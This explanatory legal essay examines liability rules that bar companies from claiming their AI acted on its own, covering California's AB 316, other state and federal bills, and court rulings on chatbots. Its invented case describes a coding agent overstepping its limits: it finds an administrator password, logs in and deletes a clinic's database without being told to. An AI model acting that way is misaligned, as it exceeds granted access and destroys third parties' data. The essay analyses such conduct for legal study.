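# Liability rules that bar the "AI acted on its own" defense, and their effect on developers' safety incentives

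## What the autonomy defense is and where it enters a lawsuit

The autonomy defense is the argument that a company is not liable because its AI, acting on its own, caused the harm. Companies have more reason to try it now that they sell and use AI agents, systems that plan and take actions, such as running code or making payments, with little human direction. An agent works out its own steps toward a goal instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, explains that the user may therefore not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Lawmakers and judges have started to respond. For example, California's legislature passed a statute, AB 316, in 2025, and a Canadian tribunal addressed the defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over a discount that an airline's chatbot had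 wrongly promised.

Most such disputes fall under tort law, the rules that let a person who suffers harm claim money from whoever wrongfully caused it. In the United States, state judges built most of these rules case by case, and legislatures amend them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating victims after an accident, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence is the purpose that concerns what a company does before an accident.

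### An invented case

A developer is a company that builds or modifies an AI model or product. A deployer uses an AI system in its own business and gives it access to data and tools. Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, and the deployer is a payroll company whose rented server also holds a dental clinic's files.

An employee of the payroll company tells the agent to free some disk space so that a failed backup can run. The agent finds an administrator password in an old configuration file, logs in with it, and deletes the machine's largest database, which belongs to the clinic. Nobody at either company told the agent to touch it. The clinic loses its appointments and patient records, closes for two weeks, and pays a specialist to rebuild what they can. Its losses total $100,000. It has no contract with the developer or the payroll company, so it sues both in tort.

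### What the clinic has to prove

The obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The clinic must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, so a defendant can defeat the claim by defeating any one of them.

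Duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the person who was harmed. A judge decides whether one exists, and in most states the judge considers foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected this kind of harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, notes that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Most courts elsewhere ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury was foreseeable, while a handful ask only whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of risk. The clinic would do better before a judge who asks the general question.

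Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care. A jury usually decides this by weighing the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the available precautions. Suppose the payroll company could have required a human to approve every deletion, at a cost of $500 a year in staff time, and a sensible manager would have estimated a 2 percent chance each year that the agent would wipe out somebody's $100,000 database. The precaution would have spared other people an expected loss of $2,000 a year, so a jury could readily find that skipping it was careless. The jury is judging the company's conduct. Ramakrishnan insists that what matters is whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might do dangerous things, whatever one thinks of the model's own behavior.

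The clinic must prove two kinds of causation. The first is factual cause, meaning that the clinic would have kept its database but for the breach. This is easy to show if the payroll company's carelessness was leaving a password where the agent could read it. The second is proximate cause, meaning that the link between breach and injury is close enough for liability to be fair. As Abungu describes the test, jurors ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that the defendant could have foreseen. A plaintiff can lose at this point because the injury was of an unexpected type, because it happened through an unexpected chain of events, or because the plaintiff was not among the people whom the conduct foreseeably endangered.

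Damage may be the hardest element for the clinic to prove. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, which is money a plaintiff loses without any such injury or damage. If a judge regards the deleted records as the clinic's property, the lost income follows from property damage and the clinic can claim it. Otherwise, the claim against both companies may fail even if neither raises the autonomy defense.

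### Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were, so the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. Courts have long applied it to owners of dangerous animals and to abnormally dangerous activities, and some scholars want to extend it to advanced AI.

Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, is partly strict. The clinic would have to prove that the developer commercially sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the loss. In principle, it would not have to prove that anyone at the developer was careless, although some tests for a defect come close to requiring that. The clinic could bring this claim against the developer but not the payroll company, which sold nothing. The claim also depends on software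 being a "product", and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether it is a product or a service.

Vicarious liability is the liability of one party, such as an employer, for wrongs done by another acting for it. If a human technician had carelessly deleted the database on the job, the payroll company would owe the clinic for the technician's negligence even if it had trained and supervised the technician well. If an AI agent deleted it instead, the claim would lose its basis, because no employee committed a wrong. Several scholars want courts to treat the AI as a person for this purpose only. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but there is no obvious human standard for a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and burns it down. An employer is also liable only for acts within the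 scope of the job, and an agent sent to buy party supplies that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange has arguably acted outside that scope.

### Four arguments under one name

"The AI did it" can mean at least four things in the clinic's lawsuit, and they go to different parts of the claim.

The companies might say that the agent is a separate actor, so the deletion was its act and not theirs. This argument about attribution is most damaging to a vicarious claim. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, explored an early version through HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An agent that defies its principal's instructions and goes off on a frolic of its own is, by ordinary legal understanding, no longer anyone's agent. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316* (2025), raised the question of whether the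 owners of a rogue AI would say that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that AI systems are "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility", and that courts should therefore attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals, as they already do with contracts that software concludes without human review. Even if a court accepted the separate-actor argument, it would defeat only the claim that rests on the agent's conduct. Claims based on human conduct would remain, because people at the payroll company left a password in a file and let an agent delete things without approval.

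A defendant can admit all that and plead an intervening cause, which is a later, independent event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The defendant would argue that although the password was left lying around, the agent's decision to look for it and use it came in between, as a burglar's decision would have. This is a dispute about proximate cause. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, expected the argument to reduce a developer's liability more often than it eliminated it, through comparative fault, the division of liability among parties according to their share of the blame. If a jury put 70 percent of the blame on the payroll company and 30 percent on the developer, they would owe $70,000 and $30,000. (If a court ever let a jury assign a share to the agent itself, the clinic would not recover that share.)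 A later act also tends not to break the link if it was predictable, an idea that Abungu traces to a dissent in an English case of 1773. A company that pleads intervening cause therefore soon has to argue about foreseeability.

Unforeseeability is the most serious of the four because it can defeat a negligence claim on duty, breach or proximate cause. Much depends on how the parties describe the event, since a general description and a detailed one can both be true. The clinic will say it was foreseeable that an agent with the power to delete files would sometimes delete the wrong ones. The companies will reply that nobody could have predicted that this agent would find a password in an old file and mistake a dentist's records for unused disk space. Some scholars make a broader argument than the companies need, and ask how a reasonable person could foresee what the system's builders could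 not.

Abungu answers that developers caused much of the unpredictability themselves by choosing accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, and that they should not benefit from it in court. Abungu therefore proposes that judges, when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the clinic. It also leaves the jury to decide breach and proximate cause on the facts. Plaintiffs may gain more from the passage of time than from a change in doctrine, because courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known when it acted, and it is hard to call a kind of accident unforeseeable after several companies have reported it.

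The remaining argument is that no human had the required intent. This doesn't defeat a negligence claim, which requires no intent, but it matters for intentional torts such as fraud and battery, where plaintiffs are more likely to win punitive damages. The problem is most acute in criminal law. As Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the software has no guilty mind in law, and the user and developer may each say that they could not predict the act. One reply, from Ramakrishnan, is that a system able to pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay would instead set aside the question of what the machine has in mind, because courts routinely infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds either.

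The dispute matters in practice when the loss is purely financial. In a variant of the invented case, the agent, told to keep the payroll company profitable, tricks the clinic into paying a false invoice. Negligence law mostly denies recovery for pure economic loss, and fraud requires an intent that no human had. Ramakrishnan calls this a remedial black hole.

A rule that bars one of these arguments may leave the rest available. If a statute bars the payroll company from arguing that the agent was a separate actor, its lawyers can still argue that the company took reasonable care and that no reasonable company would have expected what happened. This argument relies on the same facts, including the agent's independence, but it denies breach and proximate cause, which the clinic has to prove anyway. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) read AB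 316 as leaving defendants free to bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

### Who bears the loss

If the clinic in the database case loses against both companies, it cannot sue the agent instead and must bear the $100,000 loss itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, starts its draft statement on English law from the premise that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be held responsible, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The agent also has no bank account or insurance policy from which to pay damages. Lawyers call people with too few assets to pay the damages they might owe "judgment-proof", and an AI system is the extreme case. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, on "liability gaps" where "no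 natural or legal person is liable".

Under tort law, the victim ordinarily bears the loss from an accident that no reasonable care would have prevented. Autonomy is different because companies decide how much of it their systems have. If an agent's independence works as a defense, a firm can improve its legal position by supervising the agent less. By contrast, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarizes the Taskforce's final statement as saying that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in that mode. According to the Law Gazette, the panel warned that proving causation may still be a problem when systems make decisions autonomously.

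Months before the deletion, the developer had decided how thoroughly to test whether its agent would pick up stray passwords, and the payroll company had decided whether to require human approval for deletions and how much of the server the agent could reach. A firm that expects to escape liability has less reason to spend money on such precautions. One that expects to pay might take more care with each deployment, or it might deploy fewer agents and give them less freedom. It might also change nothing if its lawyers already doubted the defense. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defense theoretical and thought it unlikely to succeed, so it is unclear whether removing it changes what firms do before harm occurs.

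## Statutes that bar the defense

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence, subsection (b) bars the defense that the AI acted on its own, and subsection (c) lists what defendants may still argue. The full text is in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The definition covers any machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill as covering everything from search engines to the most advanced models, so the payroll company's coding agent qualifies.

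Subsection (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. It sets no minimum company size or model cost, and the defendant need not be a business. According to a Senate floor analysis, the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that state and local agencies that use AI might face more liability and higher insurance costs. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a guide from the law firm Baker Botts, reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a general model, to the firms that customize it or build it into a product, to the business that deploys it. Both companies in the database case are therefore covered.

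These defendants may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban applies to all civil lawsuits, including those for negligence, product liability and defamation. It creates no new right to sue, and plaintiffs have to prove the same things as before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes one supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceding that the bill would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove. If a judge treats the clinic's lost records as pure economic loss, for example, the clinic may lose with or without the section.

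Subsection (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", along with evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. An affirmative defense lets a defendant escape liability even if the plaintiff proves everything required, for example because the plaintiff sued too late. The drafting is loose, because foreseeability is normally part of what the plaintiff has to prove, but the subsection plainly lets defendants bring evidence about it.

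### From the first draft to the governor's signature

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on January 24, 2025. The first version contained only the definition and the ban, and covered defendants that "developed or used" AI. By April 28 the text also covered those who had "modified" it. The change matters for a company that retrains another firm's model for its own product, because such a company might otherwise have denied being the developer.

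TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability. It thought the ban would stop defendants from arguing about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and that companies facing unpredictable liability would invest less in AI. The Privacy Committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defense. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, objected that lawmakers were restricting defenses before it was settled when plaintiffs could sue. It also predicted a surge in lawsuits. The committee found it unclear why the bill would stifle innovation, and asked what recourse injured people would have if companies could blame their tools. TechNet's concern about foreseeability deserved a fuller answer, because the April text did not specify how far the ban went.

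By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were making a narrower complaint. In a joint letter, they said they understood why lawmakers wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI, but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal. On September 2, senators added subsection (c), which names the same three subjects as the letter.

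The Children's Advocacy Institute, a law school center that co-sponsored the bill, told Governor Gavin Newsom in a September 10 letter, *Request for Signature* (2025), that the amendments had removed the opposition and that even the opponents agreed with the principle. The Senate floor analysis still listed TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce as opponents, but staff had last checked that list on the day of the amendment. The votes fit the institute's account. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, the Assembly passed the earlier text 70 to 1 in May, and in September the Senate and the Assembly approved the final text 38 to 0 and 78 to 0. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025.

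### Whether a company can still plead unforeseeability

The Assembly staff analysis for the last vote, the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), lists the bill's provisions, including the new subsection (c), which preserves evidence relevant to foreseeability. On the next page, staff predict that AI's autonomy might prompt defendants to argue that the system acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". That aim seems hard to reconcile with subsection (c).

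In the database case, the developer would want an engineer to testify that the agent had never before searched old configuration files for passwords. On a broad reading of the ban, the clinic's lawyer could object that this is the autonomy defense reworded. If the judge agreed, the jury would not hear the argument, and the companies would lose their best defense. The clinic would still have to show that somebody was careless, for instance by letting the agent delete files without approval.

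On a narrow reading, the engineer testifies and the jury decides whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of accident. The companies still could not call the agent a separate actor or compare its use of the password to a burglar's. The developer could blame the payroll company for leaving the password in the file, but it probably could not ask the jury to assign 30 percent of the blame to the agent. That would treat the agent as one of the "other" entities in subsection (c), which comes close to the argument that subsection (b) forbids.

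The Assembly analysis illustrates AB 316 with an invented company that skips recommended safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. The staff write that the pedestrian wins under the bill if the design or testing was flawed, whatever the software "decided". They also say the accident was foreseeable, because navigation software has to cope with closed roads. So the pedestrian would have a strong case on either reading. The database case is harder because the companies can plausibly say they did not foresee the problem.

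The narrow reading has more support. Judges give a statute's words more weight than a staff analysis, and the analysis's sentence about foreclosing the argument predates subsection (c). The Privacy Committee quoted that sentence in May from an earlier Judiciary Committee analysis, and the staff seem to have carried it over without revising it. Baker Botts also reads the section narrowly, and advises that companies with reasonable safeguards, testing and documentation can still show that they acted properly. The best argument for the broad reading is that a judge should avoid leaving subsection (b) with no effect. Even read narrowly, though, subsection (b) removes the separate-actor argument and at least one version of intervening cause.

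As of December 2026, no court appears to have settled the point or even applied the section in a published ruling. The section could come up in San Francisco, where a judge has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The ban would matter only if OpenAI argued that the chatbot acted on its own. The parties could also dispute whether the ban applies to harm that occurred before 2026, because the section does not specify.

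### What lawmakers expected the ban to change

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell argued that removing the defense would encourage "careful vetting of AI products before they are used". Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) described the bill as a framework for encouraging responsible development and use. The Children's Advocacy Institute reasoned that a company has no financial reason to be careful if it can shift the blame to its AI. It compared the company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot escape a lawsuit by blaming the dog.

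The Senate Judiciary Committee similarly argued that negligence law in general gives companies a reason to invest in testing and monitoring, because they might have to pay for careless design, testing or deployment. It added that this "is the state of the law currently". If so, the incentive existed before AB 316, and the bill could strengthen it only by removing a defense that companies were relying on.

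The committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defense, and the one attempt it described was Air Canada's failed argument in *Moffatt*. The Assembly staff added that companies sued over AI had used other defenses. Some invoked the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for material that others post, while others denied that the plaintiff had proved the elements of the claim. In its letter, the institute gave an example from outside the courts. When a researcher complained that a chatbot had urged a user to commit suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, declined to act, saying that moderating such talk would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts".

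A statute's effect depends on which arguments it removes. In the database case, human approval of deletions costs $500 a year, and without it the payroll company's agent causes an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Suppose approval would prevent this loss entirely, and the clinic would win any lawsuit unless an argument about the AI's autonomy succeeded. If the separate-actor argument has a 5 percent chance of success, the company expects to pay $1,900 a year in damages without approval. Barring the argument raises this to $2,000, but the company should pay the $500 for approval either way.

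Suppose instead that the company could plead unforeseeability with an 80 percent chance of success. It would then expect to pay only $400 a year in damages, less than the cost of the approval step, so it would skip the step. A statute that barred this argument would raise the expected damages to $2,000 and make the step worth its cost. California's law probably still allows this argument, which might win, and bars only the claim that the AI acted on its own, which was already weak. The law could still influence managers who had wrongly believed that they could blame the AI, and Baker Botts did respond to it by telling clients to review their contracts with AI vendors.

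The ban could also affect incentives by changing how many people sue. The Children's Advocacy Institute expected it to reduce litigation, since companies would settle sooner with one less issue to contest and appeal. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought it might encourage plaintiffs to file suits they otherwise wouldn't have, and put the staff cost of a court day at about $10,500. Both effects are possible, and more lawsuits would put pressure on companies even if each were shorter.

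### Narrower and broader rules in other states

Utah adopted a ban two years before California's took effect. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred companies from defending themselves against certain consumer protection charges by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, committed the unlawful act or helped further the violation. It re-enacted the rule in *S.B. 226* (2025), and the rule is now section 13-77-102 of the state code, in the chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

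Utah's rule applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, and only to AI that simulates human conversation with consumers. It would cover a shop's chatbot that gives a customer a false price. It would not help the clinic, because the payroll company's agent manages a server and the clinic's claim is an ordinary tort claim. Where the rule applies, foreseeability may not be an issue, since some consumer laws make the false statement itself a violation. If a law also requires knowledge or intent, the state presumably still has to prove it, because the rule only removes a defense.

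Utah also has a criminal counterpart. Under the provision in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 76-2-107*, a person can be guilty of an offense for committing it with the aid of generative AI, or for intentionally prompting or otherwise causing the AI to commit it. Neither ground probably covers a user whose agent does something criminal and wholly unexpected, so the problem remains that no one had a guilty mind.

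Two Rhode Island bills would make an AI's independence part of the case against its developer. The earlier one, H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and of certain models derived from them. A developer would be strictly liable to an injured person who was not using the model if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it. This liability would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

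If the coding agent runs on a model of that size, the developer would probably owe damages however thoroughly it had tested the agent. The clinic was not using the agent, and a human technician who deleted a stranger's database with a stray password would probably be negligent. The developer would not be liable if the payroll company should have foreseen the accident. It would therefore want to argue that its customer could have foreseen the agent's behavior, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it would argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

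H 5224 also addresses cases where a tort requires intent or another state of mind and no human had it. If a person who acted as the AI did would have had that state of mind, the court presumes that the AI had it, and the developer cannot object that AI systems have no mental states. This might help the clinic in the false-invoice case, but the bill covers only losses that would count as actual harm in a negligence claim.

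The developer can avoid liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Ramakrishnan doubts that such a standard exists for a general-purpose assistant, but a court could apply the standard for system administrators to an agent clearing disk space. The developer also has a defense if the model performed worse than expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it, such as failing to free enough space for the backup.

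A year later, the same lead sponsor introduced H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It drops the size threshold and protects users as well as bystanders. But it also makes the human standard of care an "absolute defense", even to claims under the common law or existing statutes. Suppose the developer never tested its agent, and the agent then deletes the clinic's database because somebody had labeled it as temporary files. If a careful administrator would have made the same mistake, the developer owes nothing, even if a jury would have found the lack of testing negligent. The bill could thus reduce some developers' incentive to test while increasing it for others. Its defenses also refer to "covered models", an undefined term apparently left over from the first bill. Both bills went to the House Judiciary Committee.

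### Legal personhood and company chatbots

A statute can also declare that an AI cannot be a legal person. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published model bills that combine this declaration with a ban on the autonomy defense. Denying personhood does not by itself make any company liable, but it prevents a company from giving an AI its own legal identity and leaving victims to sue a defendant without assets.

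The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill applies only to catastrophic harm and only to the few companies that train or control the most advanced models. Under the bill, it is never a defense that a model acted on its own, acted unexpectedly or seemed to have intent. The word "unexpectedly" goes beyond California's text and makes it much harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This fits a strict liability rule, because the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The institute's companion bill on product liability also bars the argument that the model acted on its own, and it would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. Other product liability measures, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI LEAD Act in Congress, focus on when a product is defective.

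Several states have considered bills about customer service chatbots. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that these bills would make companies liable for financial losses caused by materially misleading information from their chatbots, and would reject the claim that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. The bills cover far fewer cases than AB 316, but they could do more for victims in the cases they do cover, because ordinary negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss.

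### Bills that would protect developers

Some lawmakers would instead reduce a company's liability if it meets certain safety conditions. The MultiState survey found state proposals that offer a safe harbor to companies that follow recognized practices, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that private organizations designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. The version of the bill in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have given certified systems civil immunity. By June 2025, when the bill was before the Senate Appropriations Committee, it offered only a presumption against liability that a plaintiff could rebut.

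A shield of this kind can encourage safety. A developer that doubts anyone will successfully sue it has little reason to fear negligence law, but it may still pay for an audit to get a certificate that customers and insurers value. It also knows in advance what the shield requires, whereas in a negligence case a jury decides afterward what counted as reasonable care. But full immunity removes the financial reason to do more than the certificate requires. If the certifier's checklist omits stray passwords, a developer that knows about the problem can ignore it at no legal risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 makes the general point that immunity discourages careful planning and leaves injured people to bear the loss. A presumption that plaintiffs can rebut is a better compromise, since evidence that the developer knew about the passwords could defeat it.

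At the federal level, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that existing law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human.

Two proposals in Congress would fill part of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, the bill provides for both civil and criminal liability and also covers the operators of AI agents. A company could still defend itself by showing that its limits were reasonable, which leaves room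 for evidence that it could not have predicted the attack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. Her draft would hold a developer responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

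Other federal proposals would limit what states can do. The Fulcrum describes a plan for one national AI standard under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. States could still enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. The misuse protection would not clearly cover an agent that causes harm during ordinary use. In the database case, the developer would have to argue that the payroll company misused the agent by giving it unrestricted access to a shared server.

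The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would preempt, or override, certain state AI regulations but let states protect people more strongly than the federal rules do. Its savings clause may leave much generally applicable state law in force, so ordinary negligence law should survive. Section 1714.46 is less certain to survive because it applies only to AI, although California could argue that it gives people greater protection or merely preserves the ordinary rules. Even if Congress overrode it, a California judge could still use the common law to reject the argument that the AI was a separate actor.

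## How courts and regulators attribute an AI's acts to a company

Judges began to reject the argument that an AI acted on its own before any statute required them to. Software has no legal personality, so a court that wants to hold someone liable has to find a reason to attribute the software's acts to the company. It can treat the software as the company's tool, treat the output as the company's own speech, or compare the software to an employee or to a representative who makes deals for the company. The choice affects what else the victim has to prove. A builder whose excavator cuts a neighbor's water pipe usually pays only if someone was careless with it, while an employer pays for an employee's negligence even if the employer itself was careful.

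### Chatbots and search summaries as the company's own words

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt had flown from Vancouver to Toronto and back after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But a page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

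Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, says the airline claimed its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but that phrase is the tribunal's paraphrase. The argument the tribunal first reports was broader, because it would also have freed the airline from liability for information from its human staff. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument remarkable and answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

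Because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers also had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. He found the airline careless without hearing how it had tested or monitored the chatbot, because it offered no evidence of either. It also didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. He ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

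This was a small-claims decision on written submissions, and other courts need not follow it. It is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a company that presented test records and a developed argument. The decision still influenced lawmakers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described AB 316 as an attempt to codify what Rivers had called obvious.

Aesthetify, a German cosmetic medicine practice, argued in 2026 that its chatbot had acted on its own, and lost. A consumer association had sued it in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm after the chatbot told a user that the practice's directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. Aesthetify said that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities and that no human had decided on them. It also said it could not have foreseen the false answer,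 because its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the practice's own web pages and other texts, which contained no false claims about the directors' titles.

The judges replied that Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with *Moffatt* and notes that the court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. The judges also held that the foreseeability rule Aesthetify invoked concerns violations by third parties, and that the company would have lost under it anyway, because patients were likely to ask about qualifications, a chatbot might invent an answer, and the company could easily have prevented it.

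The judges described the event in general terms, as a false answer to an obvious question, and did not ask whether anyone could have predicted the exact title the chatbot made up. They left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the error with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

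Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court reached a similar result in LG München I (2026), a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated firms. None of the pages Google cited made that link, and the first did not mention the publisher.

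German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors to harm caused by other people's websites, and held them liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because its AI summary reorganized and reworded the search results and made claims that appeared in no source, and because only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The judges also noted that the publisher could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the false statements. Google objected that users know they should check AI answers, but the judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not excuse whoever made it.

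The court granted a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such an order does not require proof of fault, so the judges did not decide whether Google had been careless or owed damages. They also did not decide whether Google must check summaries before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google can still appeal. It also reports that the judges gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction. Google must therefore answer for the summary as its own statement, but with less protection than a human author's opinion would get.

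In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on holding companies liable for what their AI systems say. The paper also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle. The courts are converging, but the law is not yet settled. They relied on different statutes, the Frankfurt court dismissed the claim because the AI summary was not false, and the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule.

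Under these rulings, a company facing an injunction gains little by proving that it tested its system carefully, because it still has to stop the false statements. Google could automatically compare each summary with its sources, which the Munich judges thought feasible, or stop showing summaries when people search for wrongdoing by a named company. Checking summaries would raise its care level, meaning its spending on precautions for each use, while showing fewer would lower its activity level, meaning the amount of use. Schneier cites tests in which about 10 percent of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that this means 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure wrongly assumes that every Google search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would be too many for people to check. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible,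 but the judges found that it had not substantiated this.

The clinic in the database case cannot argue that the AI's statements count as the company's own, because its loss came from a deletion rather than a false statement. It can argue that the agent was the payroll company's tool. That answers the argument that the AI was a separate actor, but the clinic still has to prove that someone at the company used the tool carelessly.

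### Representatives and automated contracts

US agency law does not treat an AI agent as a representative, even when it places orders and makes promises, because a representative must be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. For this purpose, "person" includes corporations but not computer programs, which the commentary classifies as instruments of the people who use them.

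Calling software an "AI agent" has no legal effect by itself. The software owes its user no duty of loyalty, and the user cannot sue it for ignoring instructions. To apply vicarious liability, a court has to extend the doctrine by analogy.

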